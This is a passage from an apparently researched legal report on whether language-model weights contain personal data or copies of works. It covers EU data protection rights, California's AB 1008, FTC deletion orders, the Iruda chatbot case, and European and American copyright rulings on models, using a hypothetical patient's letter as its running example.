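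The Council, which represents the EU's member states, has sided with the regulators on this point. Its negotiating position of 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. A Council document describes a new article that would move the test of reasonable means from the GDPR's explanatory notes into its binding text. The EDPB would have to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people.

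Part of the Commission's idea could survive in less prominent wording. A draft that member states discussed in March (Council of the EU, 2026) kept the definition, but under its explanatory text, information would be personal only for third parties with the means to identify someone. In the wedding example, the chat might then be personal data for the guest who downloaded the weights but not for a company that had published them after cutting the link to Calder's account. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, is similarly wary of the October position, writing that the definition stays the same on the surface while the new rules are meant to make AI training easier.

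None of this is law yet. The Council and the European Parliament still have to agree on a text, and Rudl reported that Parliament expected to settle its own position in February 2027. That date now looks doubtful, because the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* on 7 December 2026 that Parliament's negotiations had paused over a split in its largest group, the EPP. Until the law changes, the 2016 text of the GDPR and the Court's rulings apply.

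### What Calder can ask the company to do

Suppose Calder writes to the chatbot company and exercises all her rights under the GDPR. The company normally has one month to respond, which it can extend by two more if the request is complex. It can deal with the readable copies of her conversations fairly easily.

| Request | Chat log | Training dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Send her a copy | Search for her details and send any matches |
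| Portability | Export the chat in a format that other software can read | Usually nothing, for the reason given below |
| Correction | Add a note if the letter is wrong or incomplete | Correct the example or remove it |
| Erasure | Delete the chat | Find and delete every copy |
| Objection | Stop using the chat for training | Remove it before the next training run |

The company may reply that it can't tell which training examples are hers because it removed the account details. Under the GDPR, a company doesn't have to keep extra information about people just to handle their requests, and most of these rights don't apply if it can show that it can't identify the person. They apply again if she supplies information that lets the company identify her.

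Calder could send the company her letter, and an engineer could then search the dataset for her phone number. Anthropic's argument that it doesn't link its training material to individuals is therefore weaker when someone supplies the exact text. It is stronger when a chat has no distinctive details, or when a company only received the data from someone else. The law firm Garrigues points out that such a company may be unable to answer a request for access or erasure.

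**Access.** The weights contain no entry about Calder that the company could copy and send her. The company could run the completion test on her letter. If the model supplied her phone number and the company ruled out a lucky guess, it would have found personal data about her in the weights. If the test failed, the company could truthfully say only that it had found nothing. Sending her all the weights would tell her nothing useful and could expose other people's data. Under the GDPR, her right to a copy must not harm other people's rights.

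The right to data portability lets people take their data to another service. It covers only data they provided themselves, and only if the company relies on their consent or on a contract with them. OpenAI and Google rely on legitimate interests to train on Europeans' text chats, so Calder couldn't use this right to get the training copy of her letter or anything from the weights. But Google asks for consent to use audio recordings. If she had read the letter aloud to Gemini and agreed to let Google train on the recording, she would have a better claim to a copy of it.

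**Correction.** Suppose the chatbot starts telling people that Calder is on dialysis, which is false. The EDPB recognises that personal data obtained from a model can be inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically. The company could try to change that fact in the weights, but such an edit can fail on related questions. When Nolte and colleagues edited GPT-J's answer about the US president, the model gave the new answer to the question they had targeted but the old answer to a related one. An edit might therefore correct the answer to "What illness does Ruth Calder have?" but not to "Why does Ruth Calder go to hospital?" An output filter could block both false answers if it recognised them.

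Nolte and colleagues describe complaints to regulators alleging that OpenAI failed to keep personal data accurate, failed to comply with requests for access and correction, and did not explain where ChatGPT's information about people comes from. A regulator could rule on a false answer about a person without deciding whether the weights hold personal data, because the answer itself is personal data.

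Calder can demand erasure if, for example, the company processed her data unlawfully or relied on consent she has since withdrawn. To erase her letter from the weights, the company could retrain the model without it or attempt approximate unlearning. The EDPB suggests letting people report memorized personal data, along with the prompts that produced it, so that engineers can reproduce the problem and test unlearning methods. It also mentions techniques that "remove or suppress" personal data, but as safeguards beyond what the law requires. It doesn't decide whether suppression is enough when the law requires erasure.

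A company could argue that if a filter and tight security left nobody with a reasonable means of extracting Calder's number, the number would no longer be personal data and there would be nothing to erase. The argument's weakness is that the company's own engineers could still query the model without the filter, and the test of reasonable means includes them. The argument fails completely for weights that anyone can download. A company that has to erase data must also notify everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The developer of an open model usually doesn't know who has downloaded it.

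**Objection.** When a company relies on legitimate interests to process personal data, people can object for reasons related to their own situation. The company must then stop processing their data unless it has compelling grounds that override theirs. This right is most useful before training starts, so the EDPB suggests that companies wait a reasonable period between collecting data and using it, and let people opt out without giving a reason. If Calder objects after training, the company can leave her letter out of the next model. Her objection affects the current model only if its weights hold data about her, which she would again have to prove.

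### Models trained unlawfully

Calder's diagnosis could itself make the training unlawful. The GDPR prohibits processing health data unless a specific exception applies, and a company's legitimate interests are not one. The EDPB doesn't analyze these rules, but it cites a 2023 judgment against Meta in which the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. A large collection of chats almost certainly contains somebody's diagnosis.

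The Digital Omnibus could relax this rule through an exception for sensitive data that remains incidentally in AI training material. The EDPB and EDPS welcome the aim but want a clearer scope and safeguards throughout the model's life.

If a regulator finds that a company trained a model unlawfully, it can fine the company, restrict its use of the data or order it to erase part of the dataset. If erasing part is not possible, the regulator can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The EDPB says that any such order has to be proportionate. The regulator may consider how serious the breach was, how much personal data was involved, what a remedy would cost and whether retraining would fix the problem. An order to destroy a large model would be hard to justify because of Calder's letter alone, but much easier to justify if the company had trained on millions of people's medical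 details.

The legal treatment of later uses of the model depends on whether it still holds personal data. If it does, and the company that trained the model also runs it, an order to delete the data also prevents the company from using that data in its product. Without such an order, the unlawful training doesn't automatically make the product unlawful. But if the company relies on legitimate interests to run the model, the unlawful training counts against it when a regulator weighs those interests against people's rights.

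Another business that uses the model has to make its own checks. If a hospital licenses the chatbot to answer patients' questions, the EDPB expects the hospital to look into where the training data came from, and in particular whether a regulator or court has already found a breach. The checks should be more thorough if using the model poses greater risks to the people whose data it was trained on. For high-risk AI systems, the EU's AI Act requires the provider to declare that the system complies with data protection law. A regulator can take that declaration into account, but it is not conclusive.

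If the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the unlawful training doesn't make its later use unlawful. The regulator can still act against the company for the training, and the company would still need a legal basis for any personal data in new chats with the model. A developer that trained on Calder's letter unlawfully would therefore have a strong reason to claim that its weights are anonymous, and the EDPB tells regulators not to accept that claim without evidence.

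## California's definition, and orders to delete models or pay damages

Unlike the GDPR, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) mentions AI systems in its definition of personal information. Suppose Calder has moved to Los Angeles instead of Dublin. The CCPA gives California residents rights over the personal information a business holds about them. It applies to businesses with revenue above about $25 million a year and to some smaller ones that trade in personal data.

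California's definition of personal information covers information that "could reasonably be linked, directly or indirectly, with a particular consumer or household". An amendment, AB 1008, took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Willkie's *California Enacts 17 AI Bills in 2024* (2024). Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024), personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed or encrypted files, metadata, and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

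Read literally, the last example describes almost every chatbot. If Calder pastes in her letter and the reply begins "Ms Calder", the system has output personal information, even if its weights hold nothing about her. But the clause only lists places where personal information *can* exist, so deciding whether Calder's letter is in the weights still requires the kind of evidence described earlier.

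California also excludes publicly available information from its definition of personal information. A model that can name the US president may hold personal data under the European test, but the president's name alone wouldn't count as personal information in California.

### From "model weights" to "systems"

AB 1008 was a conservation bill until its author, Assembly Member Bauer-Kahan, rewrote it in June 2024. The rewritten bill listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks" as a format personal information can take. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), industry groups objected that weights contain no personal data and that companies couldn't answer access or deletion requests for them. Bauer-Kahan replied that models can reproduce large parts of their training data, but agreed to replace "model weights" with the present wording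 about AI systems.

The committee described removing weights from the bill as a way to make the provision clearer after "confusion from opposition", not as a concession. That weakens the argument a company could make that the Legislature removed weights because it didn't want to cover them. In a letter asking the governor for a veto, an industry coalition called weights "just numbers" and warned that the new wording could still extend the law to them (California Chamber of Commerce, *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan) California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018*, 2024). Opponents of a bill have reason to exaggerate its reach, so the letter is only modest evidence of what the wording means. The coalition also complained that the bill didn't define "AI systems", although other AI bills that year shared a definition.

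The coalition was right to dispute Bauer-Kahan's comparison of language models to ZIP files. Bauer-Kahan cited a paper called *Language Modeling Is Compression* and suggested that a business could use a model to compress personal information and send it to a buyer. A model predicts text well, so the sender needs to store only corrections to its predictions, and the buyer can rebuild the text with the same model. But the personal information is then in the compressed file, which the statute lists separately, and the model doesn't need to have been trained on that information. Bauer-Kahan's simpler and better argument was that models can reproduce some of their training text.

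The governor signed the bill on 28 September 2024.

### Whether a filter takes a system outside the definition

Suppose the weights hold Calder's phone number and the company adds an output filter that blocks it. The company could argue that the "system" is the whole product, including the filter, and that this system is no longer capable of outputting her number.

The bill's history gives this argument some support. A legislative analysis of 31 August 2024 suggested four ways to comply with a deletion request, according to *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, which Francis, Do and Gray wrote for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. A company could filter the system's inputs and outputs, leave the person's information out of the training data, fine-tune the model so that it doesn't output the information, or change the model's parameters directly. Francis and colleagues infer that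 the drafters cared mainly about what systems output, and that the bill doesn't necessarily define models as containing personal information.

The statute's wording, however, suggests that a filter does not remove personal information from the weights. The statute lists encrypted files alongside AI systems, and personal information can exist in an encrypted file even though nobody can read it without a key. The list also begins "including, but not limited to", so the weights could be a format for personal information even if the filtered product no longer fits the AI example.

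The company also can't rely on a filter that users can get around, because the system is still capable of outputting the number. The company's engineers can usually run the model without the filter too, although a court might regard that as a different system.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Letter on AB 1008* (2024) told the governor before the signing that the bill's effects would depend on the difference between models and systems. If personal information can exist in a model, Francis and colleagues write, a filter may not satisfy a deletion request, because the company has to keep the information to block it. A business that bought or licensed a model would also have the same duties as if it had bought a large database of personal information.

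Mahoney (2024), in the staff memo *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, told the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the CCPA, that AB 1008 restated existing law. On this view, people could already ask to see, correct or delete personal information in an AI system, and stop a business from selling it. The memo refers to "systems" throughout and doesn't explain how these rights would apply to weights.

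### The argument that models are not databases

Stout (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, written for the International Center for Law and Economics, argues that American privacy law regulates what a model outputs and how people use it, not what its weights might encode. One main reason Stout gives is that memorization is rare and mostly affects text that appears many times in the training data, so models seldom resemble stores of personal data. The other is that American laws generally penalize particular acts, such as disclosing information or failing to protect it.

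The second reason is strong under federal law. Stout examines five federal privacy statutes, each covering certain organizations and certain kinds of data. HIPAA, the health privacy law, applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors that handle patient records for them. It would normally cover Calder's clinic but not a chatbot company that got the letter from Calder herself.

This argument fits California's statute less well, because the statute covers personal information in any format, including paper documents and vinyl records, which aren't databases either. Stout correctly writes that the statute doesn't expressly treat model weights as personal information, but doesn't discuss its clause about AI systems, which by then had been in force for more than a year.

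The rarity of memorization is good evidence that most people's chats are not in the weights, but it can't rule out that some people's are. Stout accepts an exception where someone can reasonably link the model's parameters to a person or where the model discloses information about that person. If a model correctly completed "Ruth Calder's phone number is", this would seem to fall within the exception. The disagreement is about memorized text that the model has not yet disclosed to anyone.

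### What Calder can request in California

Calder has a right to know what personal information the company has collected about her. The company has 45 days to answer and can take another 45 if it explains why. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a business can skip a search only if it meets four conditions.

| Condition | Do the weights of a chatbot in use meet it? |
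|---|---|
| The information isn't in a searchable or reasonably accessible format | Probably |
| The business keeps it solely for legal or compliance purposes | No |
| The business doesn't sell it or use it commercially | Probably not, since the weights run a commercial product |
| The business tells the person which kinds of records it didn't search | It could |

The company therefore couldn't refuse merely because weights are hard to search. The rule doesn't specify how to search a model, though the completion test is an obvious candidate if Calder supplies the letter.

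Her right to deletion is narrower. The statute, as reproduced in Greenberg Traurig's *California Consumer Privacy Act*, limits it to information that the business "has collected from the consumer". Calder pasted in the letter herself, so it qualifies. If her sister had pasted it instead, Calder could ask to see what the company held about her but would have a much weaker claim to deletion.

To comply with a deletion request, a business can erase the information "permanently and completely" from its existing systems, de-identify it, or combine it with other people's so that it no longer identifies anyone. A filter does none of these. The company may keep a record of Calder's request to make sure her information stays deleted, and might argue that a list of blocked phone numbers is part of that record. The argument is weak if the number is still in the weights, because the company hasn't deleted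 it.

De-identification is a more promising argument for the company. Information is de-identified if nobody can reasonably use it to infer anything about a particular person or link it to them, and if the business takes precautions and publicly commits not to re-identify it. A trace in the weights that would take billions of years to extract might meet this standard, but a chat that begins "Dear Ms Calder" wouldn't, even if the company cut its link to Calder's account. In practice, the standard could give much the same result as the European test of reasonable means.

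The company could also say that deletion would take "disproportionate effort", meaning that the burden of responding would significantly outweigh the likely effect on Calder of not responding. The regulations let a business take technical limitations into account. Retraining a large model to remove one letter would probably count as disproportionate if nobody could extract it, but the balance would change if the chatbot was revealing her diagnosis to strangers. A business that never set up adequate procedures for handling requests can't claim disproportionate effort.

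A company can also delay deleting information from archived or backup systems until it restores them or next uses them commercially. If Calder's number were only in the weights of a retired chatbot, the company could keep those weights in storage without deleting the number.

### Rules and enforcement since 2025

The agency has not made a rule that settles whether weights contain personal information. But its current regulations, in force since January 2026, require some businesses to assess privacy risks before they train a model. Mahoney reported in 2024 that a draft covered large language models trained on personal information. The final text is narrower and covers training for technology that makes significant decisions about people without human involvement, and for systems that recognise faces, detect emotions, verify identities or profile people by their physical characteristics.

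A chatbot company would still fall under these rules if it let others use its model for significant decisions. A separate rule requires an assessment before a business processes sensitive information, such as medical details, and Calder's letter would be hard to exclude from that category. The company would have to state its purpose more precisely than "to improve our services". The regulations suggest differential privacy as a possible safeguard but don't require it. If training began before the rules took effect and continued afterwards, the assessment is due by 31 December 2027.

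Recent enforcement has focused on other matters. In October, the California Attorney General announced a $1.8 million settlement with Lyft because its app lacked a way to opt out of data sales (*Privacy Rights Can't Be Left in the Rearview*, 2026). In September, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy, 2026) announced action against a Virginia data broker as part of a campaign against brokers that fail to register. The agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), dated 8 October, concerns browser signals that tell businesses not to sell or share someone's data.

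Data brokers must report whether they sold or shared data with developers of generative AI in the past year, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026). These reports could help Calder find out that a broker had passed her details to such a developer, but not whether a model memorized them. No published California case appears to have applied AB 1008 to a model's weights.

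### Federal orders to delete models

A regulator can order a company to delete a model without deciding whether its weights contain personal information. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has done this when companies built models or algorithms on data they had obtained or used improperly. The remedy, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement, is meant to stop companies from keeping the benefit of data they had no right to use.

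The first case involved Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had collected Facebook users' data illegally. According to Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), the FTC's 2019 order covered "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part, from" that data. In January 2021, a settlement gave the photo app Everalbum 90 days to delete models and algorithms developed with improperly obtained user data. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains the reasoning: an algorithm is partly a product of its training data, so deleting only the photos would leave the company with something made from them.

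The advantage of such an order for Calder is that it depends on how the company made the model. The FTC would need evidence that her letter was in the training data and that the company had no right to use it there. The company's own records could supply that evidence, and nobody would have to extract the letter from the model. Deleting the whole model would also avoid the difficulties of unlearning, as long as no copies survived elsewhere.

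The words "in whole or in part" also make the remedy severe, because one improperly used letter could in principle require the deletion of a model trained on trillions of words. European regulators have to consider whether deleting a model is proportionate, and an American court or commissioner would probably hesitate to order it for similar reasons. The orders against Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum did not involve a general-purpose chatbot that millions of people relied on.

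The FTC now seems less inclined to require deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that deletion was common in privacy settlements under the former chair, Lina Khan, including those with General Motors, Weight Watchers and Amazon. On 30 March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deleting data and algorithms was among "the more extreme measures", but that all options remained available. Neither a settlement with OkCupid and Match Group, released the same day, nor a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data required deletion.

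At a Senate hearing in April, the FTC also disclaimed any role as a "general AI regulator", according to *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026). In August, it proposed a statement that focuses on whether AI companies deceive their customers and warns companies not to bury important disclosures in terms of service, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The FTC would therefore be most likely to take an interest in Calder's case if she had opted out of training and the company had used her chats anyway. Even then, the recent settlements suggest that the likely result would be an order to stop misleading people.

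### Iruda

Iruda, a South Korean chatbot for Facebook users, repeated information from people's private messages. Its developer, Scatter Lab, also ran two apps, Textat and Science of Love, that analysed people's conversations on the messaging service KakaoTalk for signs of romantic interest, and it used those conversations to build Iruda. Kang reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* that people who talked to Iruda began to see phone numbers and addresses in its replies.

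South Korea's privacy regulator found that Scatter Lab had used the messages in two ways, Jo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The company trained Iruda's model on about 9.4 billion sentences from about 600,000 users, without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. It also put about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties into a separate database. When someone wrote to Iruda, the software replied with one of these sentences.

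The personal details therefore almost certainly came from the reply database, not the weights. A system that selects its answers from stored text can repeat those details without having memorized them, just as a chatbot with a memory feature can mention Calder's kidneys when its weights contain no trace of her. Nobody appears to have publicly traced a particular phone number to its stored sentence, but the system's design makes any other explanation unlikely. Iruda is good evidence that companies can mishandle private chats, but it provides almost none about whether someone could extract a chat from a modern language model.

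The distinction also undermines Scatter Lab's defence. In January 2021, the company announced that it would destroy both the reply database and the model once the official investigations ended. Koo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that the company said there was no risk of a leak because the model had learned only patterns of conversation and stored data as "vector values". Even if that was true of the model, the database held readable sentences. The company said that it had de-identified these sentences and that each stood alone, but a sentence containing a phone number can identify someone without any context.

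Destroying the data would also have destroyed evidence. A week after the announcement, about 300 users were preparing to sue, and they asked a court to preserve the reply database and the original collection of about 10 billion messages. Kang reports that they feared they couldn't otherwise prove their losses. Someone in Calder's position might likewise want the company to delete her letter but need its copy to show what the company had done with it.

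In April 2021, the regulator imposed 103.3 million won in fines and penalties for eight violations. It found that the two apps' privacy policies mentioned "new service development", which was too vague for users to expect their messages to be used for Iruda. It also found that Scatter Lab had published AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub, together with 1,431 message sentences containing 22 first names and 34 locations. Those details were in readable text too, so their disclosure doesn't show that anyone extracted them from the models' weights.

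The users' lawsuit took much longer. On 12 June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court ordered Scatter Lab to pay affected users between 100,000 and 400,000 won each, or about $73 to $290. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court found that the company had not obtained clear and meaningful consent. It rejected the company's arguments that it had sufficiently pseudonymised the messages and that training the chatbot was scientific research. Each award is small but much larger than the regulator's sanction, which works out at about 172 won for each of the 600,000 users.

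The court's reasoning was about how Scatter Lab had used the messages, so the users didn't have to show that the weights contained them. Lee reported in July 2025 that the company had appealed (*South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*), and Hogan Lovells lists the case as under appeal.

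## Copyright rulings on whether weights contain a copy

The Scatter Lab users won damages without having to show that the chatbot's weights contained their messages. Copyright owners sometimes do have to show that a model contains their works, because the developer may have copied them for training in another country or under an exception that allows it. The owners' best remaining argument is then that the finished model is itself a copy. Courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions on that argument a week apart in November 2025. Both had to decide whether a model contained particular works, whereas the EDPB's Opinion and California's statute deal with models in general.

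### Song lyrics in OpenAI's models

GEMA, a German society that manages rights in musical works, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". GEMA argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorized the lyrics and could reproduce them almost word for word, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*.

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely agreed. According to the law firm CMS, the court considered it irrelevant that the models held the lyrics only as probability values spread across many weights. It was enough that the models could produce recognisable lyrics. EU copyright law supports this broad reading because it gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". Hogan Lovells reports that the court ordered OpenAI not to reproduce the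 lyrics or store them on any infrastructure in Germany.

OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them automatically for patterns and trends. The court applied the exception to assembling a training dataset but not to training the model, as Meese explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025).

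*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest blog post, objects that the court treated statistical representations as fixed copies, although the model contains no physical copy of the lyrics. This objection is weak, because a compressed file contains no readable lyrics either and still holds a copy. The post's stronger objection is that the ruling undermines the exception for building the dataset, which is of little use if a developer infringes copyright whenever its model memorizes a few works by accident.

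The judgment is not final. OpenAI announced an appeal, according to HÄRTING's *GEMA wins against OpenAI*.

### Melodies in Suno's model

The same chamber of the Munich court gave fuller reasons on 31 July 2026, in a case that Conventus Law describes. GEMA had sued Suno, an American company whose software turns short written prompts into songs. The case concerned the music of six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Nobody disputed that Suno had trained its models on recordings of all six.

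GEMA gave the software each song's title and lyrics, along with a musical style, but no information about melody, harmony or rhythm. GEMA repeated each prompt 4 to 176 times. Where the software produced the original melody, the court concluded that the melody could only have come from the model. The lyrics determine where the stresses fall, but a composer could set the same words to entirely different music. Luo and colleagues applied the same reasoning to phone numbers.

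Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the outputs. The court answered that repeating an identical prompt doesn't steer a model, because the input, the weights and the probabilities all stay the same. That is correct, but repetition does make a chance match more likely. A whole melody is unlikely to appear by chance in 176 attempts, and the chance of guessing the last eight digits of Calder's phone number in that many is about one in 570,000. Her diagnosis of early kidney disease is much easier to produce by chance. If one in five of the kidney clinic letters that a model invents mentions the disease, 176 attempts will almost certainly produce that diagnosis for her, even if the model has never trained on her letter.

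Suno also argued that its weights had room for less than 1% of the training data. The court found this irrelevant, because GEMA claimed only that the model held six songs, and research links memorization to how often a work appears in the training data. The earlier capacity estimates support the court on this point.

The copy didn't have to be exact either. The court compared the model to a progressively stored JPEG image, whose information is scattered through the file, and to an MP3, which keeps only what people can hear. Nolte and colleagues had used a JPEG to make a similar point about personal data. Suno argued that a copy must be stable, locatable and repeatedly retrievable. The court held that the first two conditions were met for anyone with full access to the weights, and that the law doesn't require the third.

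The ruling on the text and data mining exception could matter most to developers. The court accepted that the exception can cover the copies needed to analyse works, but not works that end up in the weights. It added that if developers can't prevent memorization with current technology, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all. Differential privacy limits memorization but left VaultGemma well behind similar models, so a developer that took the court literally would find it very hard to train a competitive model without licences.

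The court also applied American law to the training in the United States and found that it infringed copyright, but did not decide whether weights are copies under that law. Suno can appeal.

### Photographs in Stable Diffusion

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. By the time of the trial, Getty had accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and dropped its claim about training, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. It also dropped its claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. Blocking the prompts suppressed those outputs without changing the weights.

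Getty's remaining claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into the UK. The judge agreed with Getty on several points the claim required. She held that an article can be intangible, so a file of weights could qualify. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, she also found that Stability had used Getty's works in training, probably in the United States, and that offering the weights for download in the UK counted as importing them.

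Getty lost because the judge found that the finished model doesn't store the photographs it was trained on. In her judgment of 4 November 2025, which Wiggin (2025) quotes, she accepted that exposure to the photographs altered the weights during training, but found that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a branch of the British journalists' union, describes the Suno ruling as directly contradicting the Getty ruling. The two courts do describe weights differently, and Suno lost with much the same argument about learned patterns that succeeded in London. But the courts were answering different questions. GEMA pointed to particular songs that came out of the model. Getty mainly argued that the model became an infringing copy as soon as Stability made it, because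 making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, describes the finding that the weights never contained copies as based on the evidence, so the finding doesn't establish that no model could store a work. Someone who could get a particular photograph out of a model would be bringing a different case.

Hogan Lovells listed an appeal as pending in May 2026.

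### Two cases about training

The Delhi High Court's decision of 24 July 2026 in *ANI v OpenAI* concerned copies stored during training rather than copies in the weights. ANI, an Indian news agency, asked the court to stop OpenAI from using its articles, which OpenAI admitted storing temporarily. According to Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, the court held that this storage fell within ANI's right to control copying but was "fair dealing", an exception in Indian law for purposes such as research. Conventus Law's *ANI v Open AI* explains that a commercial company can rely on the exception because the relevant clause isn't limited to non-commercial use.

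A temporary copy of an article in a training dataset is readable text, like the training copy of Calder's letter, so a court can rule on it without deciding what remains in the weights. BananaIP's *AI Training, Copyright and Fair Dealing* reports that ANI also failed to establish infringement through ChatGPT's answers. These findings are provisional, and the suit continues.

The EU's Court of Justice is considering its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*. Like Company runs Hungarian news sites and says that Google trained Gemini on its articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. A Budapest court sent the Court four questions, two about training and two about the answers. On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court on how to decide, recommended that the Court refuse to answer the two about training.

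According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Advocate General said there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also said that training isn't an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publisher's right covers. Most of the dispute is about text that the chatbot retrieves from current web pages, and that text doesn't have to be in the weights.

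In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) discusses training in a part he calls hypothetical, in case the Court finds it useful. He takes the view that using protected works for training involves acts of reproduction, and he deals separately with the stages before training, the training itself and the trained model. Because this part is hypothetical and, he warns, sometimes only provisional, his discussion of the trained model can't settle the disagreement between the Munich and London courts.

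The Advocate General also thinks that the exception for text and data mining usually covers training, provided developers obtain the works lawfully and respect owners who opt out, according to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026). This is more generous than the view of the Munich court, which suggested that the exception might not cover training on protected works at all. His opinion doesn't bind the Court, though the Court often follows such opinions. It has not set a date for its judgment. If it accepts his recommendation, it won't answer the training questions in this case.

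At the hearing, Google's lawyer conceded that it's impossible to completely rule out that a statistical system will reproduce existing text, Hong reported for Courthouse News. The lawyer added that there was no evidence the model had reproduced specific articles.

### When a model counts as a copy

In December 2023, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, citing examples of GPT-4 continuing a *Times* article for hundreds of words with only scattered changes. OpenAI called the prompts misuse. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick must infringe copyright too, because someone who measured its length precisely enough could translate the digits into any article.

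Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that copying happens when a model memorizes a work during training, and that regurgitation only reveals it. They conclude that a model that has memorized a work is a "copy" of that work under American copyright law, whatever the user's intentions.

The toothpick comparison fails because the person measuring the toothpick has to supply the article, through instructions about as long as the text they locate. A one-sentence prompt can't contain the next several hundred words of a news story, so a model that writes them must have got them from its weights. The comparison works better when the prompt already includes most of the text.

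Even if a model counts as a copy, it can still be lawful, so Cooper and Grimmelmann take no position on who should win the pending lawsuits. In 2025, two federal judges in California held that copying books to train language models was fair use, an American exception to copyright that depends on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. Those cases were about the copies in the training data.

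American courts had not yet decided whether a model itself is a copy when Lemley and Cooper published *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* in 2026. They had generally rejected the broader claim that a model is an infringing adaptation of everything it was trained on. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a practical approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They consider this the most likely result under current law but unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the relevant cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

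Cooper co-wrote both articles, which are compatible because the first explains what it means for a work to be in a model, while the second predicts when judges will treat its presence as a legal copy. They lead to different results for text that a model has memorized but that nobody could realistically extract, such as the passages in Llama 3.1 70B that would take billions of years to produce. Based on the second article's prediction, a court would probably not call that model a copy of those passages.

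A judge who adopted this approach would have to decide how much effort is still straightforward, and the Suno case shows how hard that could be. The Munich court held that Suno had not infringed the right that covers on-demand access, because users who might need 176 attempts to get a song can't obtain it whenever they choose. Yet the court treated the same outputs as proof that the weights held a copy. An American judge might conclude from the 176 attempts that the weights don't contain one.

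### What carries over to a private chat

The Munich rulings help Calder most against the argument that weights can't hold her letter because they are only numbers. Denmark's and Hamburg's data protection regulators relied on a version of that argument, which a German court has now rejected twice. Copyright judgments don't bind data protection regulators, though. A company could also cite the London judgment, but it concerned photographs and one image model, and so is weak evidence about a letter that a language model can complete word for word.

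The prediction in *Probabilistic "Copies"* also resembles European data protection law, because under both the legal outcome depends on how hard it is to extract the text. The data protection test is stricter, since a model could fail the EDPB's anonymity test even if extraction is far from straightforward.

Evidence like that in the music cases is much harder to produce for a chat. A famous song appears all over the web in recordings, lyrics and cover versions, while Calder may have pasted her letter into a chatbot only once. GEMA could also compare each output with a published work, a check that anyone could repeat. Calder could compare an output with her own copy of the letter, but a stranger without a copy could not check the result.

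Small errors can matter more for privacy than for copyright. A song with a few wrong notes is still recognisable, and the Munich court didn't require an exact copy, but if a model gets one digit of Calder's phone number wrong, the number leads to somebody else. Copyright also probably doesn't protect a sentence as short and plain as "Ruth Calder has early kidney disease", although it reveals the most sensitive fact in the letter.

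Copyright protects an author's expression, not the facts, while data protection law covers information about a person whatever the wording. The table shows how this difference affects four things a model might produce.

| Output | Copyright | European data protection law |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's standard paragraphs, word for word | Possibly a copy | Not about Calder |
| Calder's whole letter | Possibly a copy | Health data about her |
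| Her diagnosis in different words | Only a fact, so not protected | Health data about her |
| A false statement that she has asthma | No copy of the letter | Personal data about her, though inaccurate |

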